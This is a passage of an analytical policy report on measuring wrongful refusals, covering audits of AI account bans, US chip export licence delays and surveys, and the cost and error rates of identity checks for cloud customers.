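The sample need not be large. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 random bans from the first half of 2026 and find that 30 were wrong. The estimated error rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.1% to 4.3%, or about 240,000 to 485,000 wrongful bans. That range is far narrower than the appeal figures allow, and reviewers would need to check only about 0.25% as many cases as users appealed. Sampling separately by the reason for the ban, and by whether the customer pays, would show where errors are most common. A few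 thousand extra cases would be enough to compare the main groups.

If the company chooses the camouflage accounts at random from active accounts, it can also use them to estimate what share of its users are legitimate, which it needs for the denominator of the false-positive rate. Reviewing the camouflage accounts also reveals some of the misuse that the company failed to catch.

Blind reviewers still make mistakes. If they judge only 3% of bans to be wrong, but misjudge one correct ban in 50, most of the apparent errors would be their own. The company can measure this by adding test accounts whose history it knows, such as ones its own staff have run, and by giving each case to two reviewers who work separately. A harder problem is that reviewers see the same evidence as the system that issued the ban. If a shared internet address makes a student look like part of a fraud ring, a reviewer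 may well make the same mistake. The company could partly correct for this by asking the owners of the sampled accounts to explain their activity, including those who would never have appealed unprompted, though some won't reply and fraudsters will lie.

An audit would also intrude on privacy, since staff would read the conversations of people who hadn't asked for a review. But Anthropic's staff already examine accounts before some bans and after appeals, so an audit would extend an existing practice to a small number of extra users. Anthropic's Transparency Hub has no such audit. The company could run one without changing its enforcement, and outside reviewers would make the result more convincing, because Anthropic has an interest in finding its own bans correct.

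## Chip licence records and surveys of exporters

The US government publishes how many export licence applications it processes and how long they take on average, and two organisations have surveyed exporters. These sources measure delays fairly well, but they provide much less information about how many legitimate sales the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has blocked, and chip controls have no equivalent of Anthropic's count of overturned bans.

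### The steps of a licence review

If BIS meets its nine-day deadline and the other agencies meet their 30-day deadline, an application should be ready for a decision by about day 39. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to an Advisory Committee on Export Policy, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The 90-day limit leaves about 51 days to resolve such disputes.

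AI chips bound for China go through the same steps, but an exporter who wants case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule must also meet conditions about the buyer's customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the buyer to screen its customers rigorously enough to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of them. For a Chinese cloud provider, the list could include nearly every customer. If an application includes neither the required certification nor a promise to supply it before export, the bureau reviews it under a presumption of denial.

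These conditions pass some of the screening on to the buyer. If a Chinese data centre turns away a harmless start-up to satisfy its American supplier, US export controls have produced a false positive, but BIS records only an approved licence.

The case-by-case policy is still in force, since none of the four changes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in November 2026 withdraws it. Under one of them, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which will add to its workload. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. Under the new rule on remote access, data centres already supplying significant computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions,"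 according to Morrison Foerster. A data centre that applied on the first day could miss the deadline even if BIS took no longer than the law allows.

The Entity List names foreign parties that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a security or foreign policy risk and that generally cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by parties on this list or on a similar list of military users. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

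A blacklist that only names companies lets them buy through subsidiaries. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made this complaint about the suspension of the ownership rule in a July letter to the Commerce Department. An ownership test closes this gap but also catches harmless subsidiaries, such as a hotel owned by a weapons manufacturer. Nobody can count these errors while the rule is suspended, but exporters have been asked what they expect if it returns. In *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, a survey report for the US-China Business Council, Zheng (2026) found that 85% of companies expected a moderate or severe impact on their business.

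### The official figures

BIS processed 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023 and denied 2% of them, taking 38 days on average, according to Marine Link, a shipping news site. It approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The 2025 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, which gives no approval or denial rate. Multiplying the number of applications by the average time gives the total waiting in each year:

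| | Fiscal 2023 | Calendar 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 37,943 | about 30,500 | −20% |
| Approved | 85% | not given | |
| Denied | 2% | not given | |
| Average processing time | 38 days | 62 days | +63% |
| Total waiting, in application-days | 1.44 million | 1.89 million | +31% |

Exporters therefore waited longer in total even though BIS handled a fifth fewer applications. At the 2023 average processing time, the 2025 applications would have taken 1.16 million application-days, so slower processing added about 730,000.

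The official average licensing time had already reached 60 days in calendar 2024, before the change of administration. Critics of BIS's current leadership usually compare 2025 with 2023, which makes the slowdown look more recent than it was. BIS points out that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025. The average therefore offers little support for the claim that licensing became much slower in 2025, although particular industries could have seen large changes that it doesn't show.

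The comparison is also imprecise because fiscal 2023 ran from October 2022 to September 2023, while the later figures cover calendar years. A bigger problem here is that the totals include everything BIS controls, from firearms to laboratory equipment. The 100 extra applications a year that BIS expected from the January 2026 rule are about 0.3% of its workload. Even if BIS took a year to process each one, its overall average processing time would rise by only about a day.

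### Why denials are a poor measure

A count of denials would include correct ones. BIS denied 2% of applications in fiscal 2023, or about 760, and does not publish enough about them for an outsider to judge which buyers were harmless. It neither approved nor denied another 13%, or about 4,900. BIS presumably returned most of these without action, perhaps in some cases because the exporter didn't need a licence.

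If every approved application was legitimate, the false-positive rate per application that year was between zero (if every unapproved application deserved to fail) and 15% (if none did). This range leaves out exporters who never applied. Several companies told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing certain opportunities because licensing had become too unpredictable, and 20% of respondents were restructuring their business to avoid some categories of controlled goods.

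Records released in November 2026 show similar problems for AI chips. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licence information that is normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

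BIS had thus approved about 26% of the chips, but the other 74% is not a refusal rate. BIS's tables are dated 11 May 2026, less than four months after the new policy took effect, so some applications may still have been under review. The figures also count chips instead of applications, so one very large order could outweigh dozens of small ones.

An approval can also be for fewer chips than the exporter wanted. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the amounts approved for nine pairs of suppliers and Chinese buyers. Seven are for exactly 75,000 chips, including Nvidia's sales to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and AMD's to the ride-hailing company DiDi. So many companies are unlikely to have independently wanted the same number. BIS may have set a ceiling for each buyer, in which case some of these approvals were partial refusals.

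An approval also doesn't mean that the buyer received any chips. BIS's tables mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped." In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). If a licensed supplier chooses not to ship, the buyer's loss is not a licensing error, and an analyst who counted deliveries would wrongly blame BIS for it.

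### Delay before approval

The delay before approval is a better measure of the burden on legitimate exporters. When BIS approves an application, it has judged the sale acceptable, so outsiders don't have to guess whether the exporter deserved a licence. Successful appeals against account bans have the same advantage, but they cover only people who chose to appeal, while every approved licence has a processing time.

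Only the days beyond a limit, such as the legal 90, should count. Writing *t* for the days an approved application took and *T* for the limit, the excess delay is the sum over all approved applications of:

max(0, *t* − *T*)

An average processing time can hide long delays for a few exporters. Suppose an agency approves 100 applications, 90 of them in 30 days each and the other ten in 350. The average is 62 days, the same as BIS's in 2025. With a limit of 90 days, the excess delay is 2,600 application-days, all of it borne by ten exporters. If every application had taken 62 days, the average would be the same but there would be no excess delay.

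BIS describes its average of 62 days as "significantly less than the 90-day statutory benchmark." But the 90-day limit applies to each application, and an agency can miss it in a tenth of cases while its average stays well below 90 days. The UK government publishes a more useful statistic, the share of applications closed within a set time. Its *Strategic export controls commentary* reports that in the first quarter of 2026, officials closed 66% of standard individual licence applications in their LITE system within 20 working days and 92% within 60. Sixty working days is about 84 calendar days, so a similar figure for the United States would show roughly how often BIS exceeds its limit.

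Delay is also an imperfect measure. BIS sometimes approves a sale to someone who goes on to misuse the goods, and the wait before that approval was not a burden on a legitimate user. An application may also take longer because officials are negotiating conditions that make an otherwise risky sale acceptable. If an approval comes only because the policy changed, as it did for H200 chips in January, the earlier wait doesn't show that the reviewers were slow. Applications that BIS never decides aren't counted, although their exporters may have suffered most.

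### What end-use checks could reveal

BIS sends officers abroad to check what happens to some exports. It completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Only 54 took place before a licence decision, to find out whether a buyer was reliable, and the other 1,786 were visits after shipment.

Checks before a decision give more direct evidence on false positives. If an officer visits a suspicious-looking buyer and finds an ordinary factory, the visit has revealed a mistaken suspicion that might have led to a wrongful denial. But 54 checks is fewer than one for every 500 applications. Checks after shipment mainly find wrongful approvals, because they can only cover goods that BIS let through. If BIS approved 85% of applications in 2025 and each visit concerned a different licence, officers checked only about 7% of approvals.

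Visits after shipment could still provide indirect evidence about denials if BIS concentrated on borderline approvals, such as those that went to the Operating Committee because the agencies disagreed. If officers checked 200 of these and found misuse in four, a slightly stricter standard that refused all 200 would have blocked 196 harmless buyers to stop four dangerous ones. Applications that BIS narrowly refused are probably only slightly riskier, so most of those refusals would be false positives too. If officers instead found misuse in 100 of the 200, BIS would have good reason to become stricter.

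This test would need the results of the checks, but BIS's annual report gives only the number conducted. The State Department, which licenses weapons, publishes results for its own checks. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. If officials choose suspicious cases to check, as they have good reason to, that share will be much higher than the share for all exports. Checking a random sample would avoid this problem, as it would for account bans.

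More data may exist than is public. A law that President Trump signed requires BIS to report to congressional committees every year on end-use checks and on certain licence applications involving listed companies, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*.

### Two surveys of exporters

Exporters know things that BIS's totals leave out, such as whether a customer gave up waiting. CSIS surveyed them between January and March 2026 through three technology and semiconductor associations. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran a quick survey in July.

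| | CSIS | US-China Business Council |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive responses | 31 | 31 |
| Main industries | Semiconductors (about two-thirds) | Technology, manufacturing, energy, healthcare |
| Long waits | 56% had average reviews of over 180 days | 66% had licences pending for at least three months |
| Longest waits | 33% had averages of 300–390 days | 31% had licences pending for one to two years |
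| Lost business | 54% lost business or contracts | 73% lost sales to Chinese competitors |
| Money involved | 76% had over $10 million in exports delayed | 36% lost at least tens of millions of dollars |

The samples for individual questions are even smaller, because not every company answered every question. CSIS's figures on review times are consistent with answers from 27 companies, 15 of which reported average reviews longer than 180 days. Even if those 27 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 37% to 72%. The Council's percentages for lost business are all multiples of one-eleventh, so they probably come from 11 or 22 companies. If the number is 11, the 73% figure represents eight companies.

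Neither sample was random, and a company that has waited a year for a licence has more reason to respond than one that got its licence in three weeks. CSIS acknowledges this and adds that 94% of its respondents had more than 500 employees. Small exporters could be faring worse, since 94% of the companies surveyed had full-time compliance staff and several had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS just to learn the status of an application. The Council represents companies that would benefit from the faster licences its report argues for. The two surveys may also include some of the same companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the samples were independent.

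CSIS asked about the value of delayed exports, which is not the same as the loss caused by the delay. If a company ships $100 million of goods 120 days late and pays 8% a year to finance them, the delay costs it about $2.6 million. If the customer buys from someone else, the company loses its whole profit on the sale. The largest answer was $6.5 billion, which CSIS treats as an extreme outlier that may cover a whole product line. Over a third of respondents wouldn't or couldn't give a figure.

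Both surveys suggest that many buyers go elsewhere. In the Council's survey, 82% of companies said that comparable foreign products existed for the items in their pending applications, and 64% said that both Chinese and other foreign suppliers made them. If they are right, holding up these licences prevents little harm, just as blocking a chatbot's answer prevents little harm when another chatbot will give it. But companies seeking licences have an incentive to exaggerate how good the alternatives are, and their quality surely varies by product, since an older industrial component is easier to replace than one of Nvidia's best chips.

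About a third of the Council's respondents mentioned delays in getting "deemed export" licences, which a company needs before it shares controlled technology with a foreign national working in the United States. While the company waits, an engineer may be unable to join the project they were hired for.

### Why the surveys and the official average differ

More than half of CSIS's respondents reported average waits of over 180 days, while the official average is 62 days. Such waits cannot be typical of applications in general, because with an average of 62 days, at most 34% of processed applications could have taken 180 days or longer, even if BIS had decided all the others instantly.

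Much of the gap probably comes from what the companies sell and where. Most of CSIS's respondents make semiconductors or related technology, and China is a primary market for 77% of them. Those exporting mainly to China reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the rest. China cannot explain the whole gap, because 135 days is still more than twice the official average, though that median is based on only seven companies. Licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Semiconductor Industry Association data reported by Transport Topics. Chip licences may therefore take somewhat longer than others even for exports to allies.

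The survey also weights companies equally, so a firm that files three difficult applications a year counts as much as one that files 500 routine ones. BIS's average is mostly determined by routine applications. In the earlier example with 100 applications, a survey of only the ten exporters with long waits would produce an average of 350 days, and both that figure and the agency's 62 would be correct.

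Unfinished applications widen the gap further. BIS averages the applications it has processed, so one pending for two years doesn't affect the average until BIS decides it. An exporter asked about waiting times will think of that application first. Suppose an agency decides 100 applications in 30 days each and leaves 20 others untouched for a year. Its average for that year is 30 days. If it clears the 20 the next year, its average will rise even as its service improves. Several of CSIS's respondents said BIS seemed to be holding applications for China at the final stage until its leadership settled on a policy, which is the kind of delay the official average leaves out.

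Finally, the periods differ. CSIS's respondents answered in early 2026, and 78% said that waits had grown over the previous 12 months. Self-selection must also explain part of the gap, but nobody can say how much without knowing how long the companies that didn't respond waited. BIS could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing median times by product and destination, and the age of its pending applications.

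### BIS's defence of stricter review

In its annual report, BIS claims that its current leadership ended the previous administration's practice of "rubber-stamping export license applications." Its main evidence is that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16 such licences. At the Biden administration's average pace, it would have granted about 390 in that time.

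This is a real change in policy, but it explains little of the slowdown. Licences for listed companies averaged about 525 a year under Biden, or roughly 1.4% of the applications BIS processed in 2023. If officials spent an extra 200 days on each, the overall average would rise by only about three days. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the earlier licences led to harm, which we would need to know to call them mistakes.

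BIS also cites smuggling. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China illegally through front companies in Southeast Asia. The case is evidence that demand for banned chips is large and well organised. However, the defendants allegedly evaded the licensing system, so a slower review of honest applications would not have stopped them. The House committee's records are more relevant to licensing, because the committee says that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts. If that is true, checking the intermediaries in those applications carefully justified some delay.

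If each of the 730,000 extra application-days cost exporters $1,000, the slowdown since 2023 would cost them about $730 million a year. Under the break-even rule, the extra scrutiny would have to avert at least that much harm to be worthwhile. That is plausible if it keeps large numbers of advanced chips from a hostile military. But delay averts harm only if officials use the time to examine applications, and there are signs that many applications sit in a queue.

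BIS has lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its staff, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*. Bloomberg's sources said that Kessler insisted on personally examining nearly every application and told companies to "simply call him to have a license approved." CSIS's respondents described long waits before BIS assigned anyone to their case. None of this would help BIS tell smugglers from honest exporters. If a phone call can speed up approval, companies with connections have an advantage, regardless of how risky their exports are.

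Kessler may also have hurried some of the most sensitive applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that he pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales. The buyers BIS approved included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War designates as Chinese military companies. The report is hard to reconcile with a policy of uniformly stricter review, though BIS might reply that the January conditions make these sales safe.

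In her letter, Warren accuses BIS of being both too slow and too lax. She says that applications from companies doing routine business have stalled, while BIS has added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025 and has reportedly declined to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. Both complaints can be true, because an understaffed agency can both delay legitimate exporters and miss dangerous buyers. Warren asked BIS to explain the 62-day average and to disclose how many applications it had received and how many it had processed. Comparing the two numbers would show whether the backlog is growing. BIS's denial rate for 2025 would help distinguish stricter review, which should raise the rate, from a longer queue, which would leave it about the same.

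## Cost estimates for identity checks at cloud providers

Cloud providers rarely publish how many customers they turn away, so the most detailed official numbers on their identity checks are forecasts. The Commerce Department published them in January 2024 with its proposal to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The forecasts include the cost of staff time for the checks but not the cost of wrongly rejecting legitimate customers. Government tests of identity-checking products give an idea of how many customers could be wrongly rejected.

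### What the proposal requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal defines cloud services broadly, as any product that lets customers run their own software on rented processing, storage or networks, including free trials and proxy services. It applies to American companies that sell or resell these products, but not to foreign subsidiaries of American providers. However, a provider would have 30 days to drop a foreign reseller that it knew had not fixed a deficient identity programme.

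Anyone located in the United States counts as a US person, so a Brazilian student in Boston would not need to be verified until moving back to São Paulo. If the customer is a company, the provider must also identify every "beneficial owner," meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. An American start-up could therefore face checks because one founder lives abroad.

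The provider would collect each foreign customer's and foreign beneficial owner's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, along with the internet addresses used to access the account. The department left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. Providers could check identities with documents, other evidence or both, as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was.

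Each provider would write its own procedure for customers it couldn't verify, including redress, and the proposal sets no deadline for resolving complaints. The proposal also seems inconsistent about provisional access, since one provision requires verification before an account opens and another allows restricted use in the meantime. Having a restricted account for two weeks would burden a legitimate customer much less than having no account.

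Some customers could lose access even after proving who they are. The Commerce Secretary could restrict or ban accounts for everyone in a country where many people use American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary would first have to consider the effect on legitimate business, but a ban would still block every harmless customer in that country. Judged by the rule's purpose, these blocks would be errors, and better identity checks would not reduce them.

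A provider could also apply for an exemption from the identity requirements by running an approved programme to detect and respond to suspicious activity. The provider's mistakes would then resemble wrongful account bans more than failed identity checks.

### The proposal and the Remote Access Security Act in late 2026

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the proposal. President Trump has also revoked part of its legal basis, the 2023 executive order behind the provisions on foreign resellers and AI training reports. The basic identity checks are based on an earlier order from January 2021.

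The department has since addressed remote access through chip licences, under the November rule on data centres abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would regulate the rental itself. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026), the bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that the Bureau of Industry and Security could require licences for remote access to controlled items and penalise violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

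Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and there is no sign that it has become law since.

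The scope of the bill is also unsettled. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A broader definition would close more loopholes but subject more legitimate customers to checks. The number of customers affected would depend mostly on the rules the agency wrote under the bill. Any licence requirement based on who the customer is would require providers to identify their customers, with the same risk of mistakes as under the 2024 proposal.

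### How the department estimated the cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the 2024 proposal would cost American companies between $276,633 and $171.7 million a year. It divided the work into seven tasks and multiplied the number of firms doing each task by the staff hours and the hourly cost. It doubled average wages to allow for benefits and overhead, which gave $118 an hour for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer. It spread one-off costs over ten years at a discount rate of 7%.

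For checking new customers, the calculation is:

yearly cost = firms × share affected × new accounts per firm × hours per account × hourly cost

The low estimate is 25 × 0.8 × 100 × 0.33 × $118 = $77,880. The high estimate is 1,837 × 1 × 1,000 × 0.33 × $118 = $71,532,780. The full model looks like this:

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 | 132 |
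| Developing an identity programme | $25,122 | $2,307,484 | 92 |
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 | 919 |
| Updating the programme | $97,440 | $72,789,288 | 747 |
| Yearly certification | $34,580 | $6,644,429 | 192 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 | 220 |
| Processing reports on foreign resellers and customers | $25,525 | $15,155,250 | 594 |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 | 621 |

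Most of the range comes from the number of firms. The low estimate assumes 25, the department's count of core cloud providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the 2020 census data, although the department says most of them probably don't resell cloud services. If the high estimate used 25 firms and kept its other inputs, the total would be $2.3 million, about eight times the low estimate.

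The remaining difference comes mainly from how much work each firm does. In the low case, a firm opens 100 new foreign accounts a year and updates its programme once, which takes a manager 20 hours. In the high case, it opens 1,000 accounts and updates its programme three times, and each update takes 80 hours. Checking customers and updating programmes make up 84% of the high estimate.

Neither case resembles the actual market. In the low case, 20 firms open a total of 2,000 new foreign accounts a year, but the department says four large providers dominate the industry. In the high case, about 1.8 million accounts are spread evenly across firms, nearly all of them small resellers. If one large provider opened 1 million foreign accounts a year, checking them at 20 minutes each would cost it about $39 million, or 140 times the low estimate for the whole industry. That figure is probably too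 high, because a provider of that size would presumably automate most of the work. The true cost could fall outside the department's range.

The department's estimate of the government's own costs also has an arithmetic problem. It gives $409,200 for reviewing 500 notifications, but its inputs, two staff spending ten hours each on every notification at $102.30 an hour, come to $1,023,000.

### What the estimate leaves out

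These estimates cover only the staff time of American providers. They do not include customers' time, sales lost when customers fail a check or go elsewhere, or the cost to foreign resellers of running their own programmes. A provider that wrongly rejected half of its genuine applicants would therefore have the same estimated costs as one that rejected none.

The estimate leaves out losses from wrongful refusals partly because the department set out to measure the burden on American companies, and the customers affected are mostly foreign. But the American provider also loses a sale when it wrongly refuses a customer, so even an estimate limited to domestic costs should include some of the loss.

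Adding the harm to customers would take two more numbers. Writing *f* for the share of legitimate applicants that the check wrongly rejects and *C* for the average loss to each of them:

customers' loss per legitimate applicant = *f* × *C*

Nobody has published *f* for cloud providers' identity checks. The closest evidence comes from tests of products that compare a photo of an identity document with a selfie.

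### Measured errors in identity checks

The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to US government agencies, recruited volunteers to test five commercial products for remote identity verification between August 2023 and April 2024. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed results from the 3,991 people who completed all five tests. The volunteers photographed their identity cards and faces on their own phones, as real customers would. Staff reviewed the attempts by hand to keep fraudulent ones out of the results.

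The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of genuine users. Three others rejected 14.3%, 14.6% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. These errors are labelled false negatives in the paper because a successful check is the positive result. A customer's chance of rejection could therefore depend heavily on which product the cloud provider uses.

One product, which had an overall rejection rate of 15.8%, rejected Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones significantly more often. Another was significantly more favourable to Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. Fatima and colleagues call the best product equitable because every group's error rate was within 4.5 percentage points of the average. But a product could pass that test while rejecting 7% of one group and 14% of another, so the result rules out very large differences between groups but not smaller ones that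 would still matter to customers.

The rejection rates could be too low for a real service because the study excluded volunteers who gave up partway, who may have had more trouble than those who finished. They could also be too high, because nobody told participants whether they had passed, so they couldn't correct a blurred photo and try again. If every attempt were independent, the best product's rejection rate would fall from 10.5% to about 1.1% after two attempts. But if half of the people it rejected had a lasting problem, such as a worn card or a poor phone camera, more than 5% of all users would still fail however often they tried.

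To find out how much retries help, researchers would need to know why people failed. GSA planned to look at which step rejected the most people and whether people with newer phones did better, according to its *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*.

The study also did not report how much fraud the products caught, so it can't show whether the strict ones caught enough to justify the extra rejections. A 2025 test for the Department of Homeland Security measured both wrongful rejections and missed fraud in seven systems that check identity documents. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four systems rejected too many genuine documents to meet the department's minimum standard and five accepted too many fraudulent ones.

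Results varied widely between systems. One rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones, so it was more likely to accept a fraudulent document than a genuine one.

Systems did better at matching faces to documents. Ten of 16 met the minimum standards in that part of the test, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. If a provider's check combines both steps, most of its errors may come from the document step.

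Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that, after an earlier round of testing, the Department of Homeland Security recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted that advice in its digital identity guidelines. In its proposal, the Commerce Department asks whether it should refer providers to those guidelines. Even if each step met the 10% limit, the overall error rate could exceed 10%. If a document check, a face match and a test that the person is physically present each wrongly rejected 5% of genuine users, and the errors were independent, the combined rate would be 14.3%.

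### Applying these rates to cloud customers

These rates are at best a rough guide to what foreign cloud customers would experience. The GSA volunteers came from the United States and its territories, and the 2025 document test used identity documents from Maryland and California. In the earlier round, results already varied with the issuing state and the phone used. Checks on documents from dozens of countries, in many languages and formats, could easily go wrong more often.

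Wrongful rejections can be more common for company accounts because the provider may need to verify several people. Suppose a foreign start-up has four founders who each own 25%. If each founder has a 10.5% chance of being wrongly rejected and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrongly rejected is about 36%, more than three times the rate for one person.

Some providers could do much better than the tested products. The proposal does not require selfies, and a provider might verify a large company from business records or a long payment history. Staff could also resolve a failed scan by phone. The GSA figures are most relevant to individuals and small companies that sign up online, since they have no existing relationship with the provider.

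Banks have much longer experience with identity checks, often called know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The proposal uses the same test as American banks, which must form a reasonable belief about each customer's true identity. But banks close many accounts because of suspicious transactions, so those closures are a better comparison for bans by AI companies than for failed identity checks. Banks' screening of names against sanctions lists is more relevant here, because the Commerce Department expects cloud providers to compare customers with government lists of known malicious cyber actors. A customer who shares a name with someone on a list could pass every document check and still be refused.

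The department's model implies that checking one new account costs the provider $38.94. With a false-positive rate of 10.5%, counting customers' losses would double that cost if each wrongful rejection cost the person about $371. At the worst product's rate of 53.1%, an average loss of only $73 would double it. A student who signs up with another provider ten minutes later loses far less than $371, but a research group that misses a deadline because it can't rent chips could lose far more.

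### Yearly reports of failed checks

The proposal would require providers to certify every year that they had reviewed and updated their identity programmes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the proposal, the certification would include how often a provider had failed to verify a foreign customer and how often it had refused to open an account. The rule's text requires less. Providers would have to attest that they had tracked the number of verification failures and recorded how each was resolved, but the section on yearly certification doesn't clearly require them to submit the number. They would also have to report how many foreign customers held accounts without being verified.

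Even if every provider sent in its counts, the department could not tell how many of the rejected customers were genuine. Suppose a provider has 10,000 foreign applicants, ten of whom use false identities. Its check catches nine of the ten and wrongly rejects 10.5% of the genuine applicants, so the provider reports about 1,058 failures. If 100 applicants used false identities and the check caught 90, the provider would report about 1,130. A tenfold rise in fraud would therefore raise the reported number by only about 7%.

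Comparing providers by their failure counts would be equally misleading. A company that reported 200 failures might have a more accurate check than one that reported 1,000, or it might let more false identities through. The counts would also miss anyone who abandoned the application when asked for a passport, and one person who tried three times could appear as three failures.

Records of how each case was resolved would be more informative. If 600 of the 1,058 rejected applicants later proved their identities by another method, about 57% of the rejections would be known mistakes, assuming the second check was reliable. As with overturned account bans, this would be a minimum. The proposal would leave most of these records with the providers. It would require them to keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used, which doesn't fit applicants who never got an account.

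Regulators could measure wrongful rejections directly by recruiting volunteers with genuine documents to apply for accounts, much as GSA did. If 1,000 volunteers applied to one provider and it wrongly rejected 100, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 12%. The volunteers would need to come from many countries, and the provider must not know which applicants were volunteers. The test would also measure how long the redress process took and how many people it helped.

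### Objections and the department's case

The department had asked for comments in 2021, before it wrote the proposal, and received 21. Commenters generally supported verifying identities, and many supported keeping customer records, but most were concerned about the cost. Some wanted the freedom to adapt checks to the risks of each service, which the proposal largely gives them. Others warned that the power to restrict whole countries would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States.

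A more fundamental objection was that skilled attackers would get past identity checks anyway. The 2025 document tests partly support this, since the system with the lowest rate of wrongful rejections accepted about one fraudulent document in seven. Attackers can also steal a real customer's account. If the checks mostly stop honest people with worn documents, the rule would hurt legitimate customers more than better-prepared attackers.

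The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that the checks would also help investigators after an attack. Foreign attackers can rent American servers, use them briefly and move to new ones before investigators obtain records through the courts. Resellers may not know who their customers are. Verified names, payment details and internet addresses would make it easier to trace an attacker and warn other victims. Even a record with a false name can be useful if the same payment card or internet address appears in several attacks.

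This is a good argument for collecting records, but a weaker one for refusing people whose documents fail a check. A provider could give those customers a restricted account, monitor it more closely and keep trying to verify them. That would preserve much of the value for investigators while burdening legitimate customers less. It would be riskier for services that someone could use to do serious damage within hours, such as large amounts of computing power for an automated attack, so providers would have reason to set tighter limits on those services.

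The department also considered exempting small providers, which would have spared many companies the cost of compliance. It rejected the idea because attackers could then use those providers to reach larger networks. Small resellers could instead adopt the identity programme of the company whose services they resell. This saves them money, but a customer wrongly rejected by one reseller could then be rejected by the many others using the same programme.

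The department said it lacked the data to estimate how much money the rule would save by preventing attacks. If an average attack cost $10 million, the rule would have to prevent about 17 a year to cover the high estimate of providers' costs, but only one every 36 years to cover the low estimate. Counting the losses of wrongly rejected customers would raise both thresholds.

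## Case reports, including the June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5

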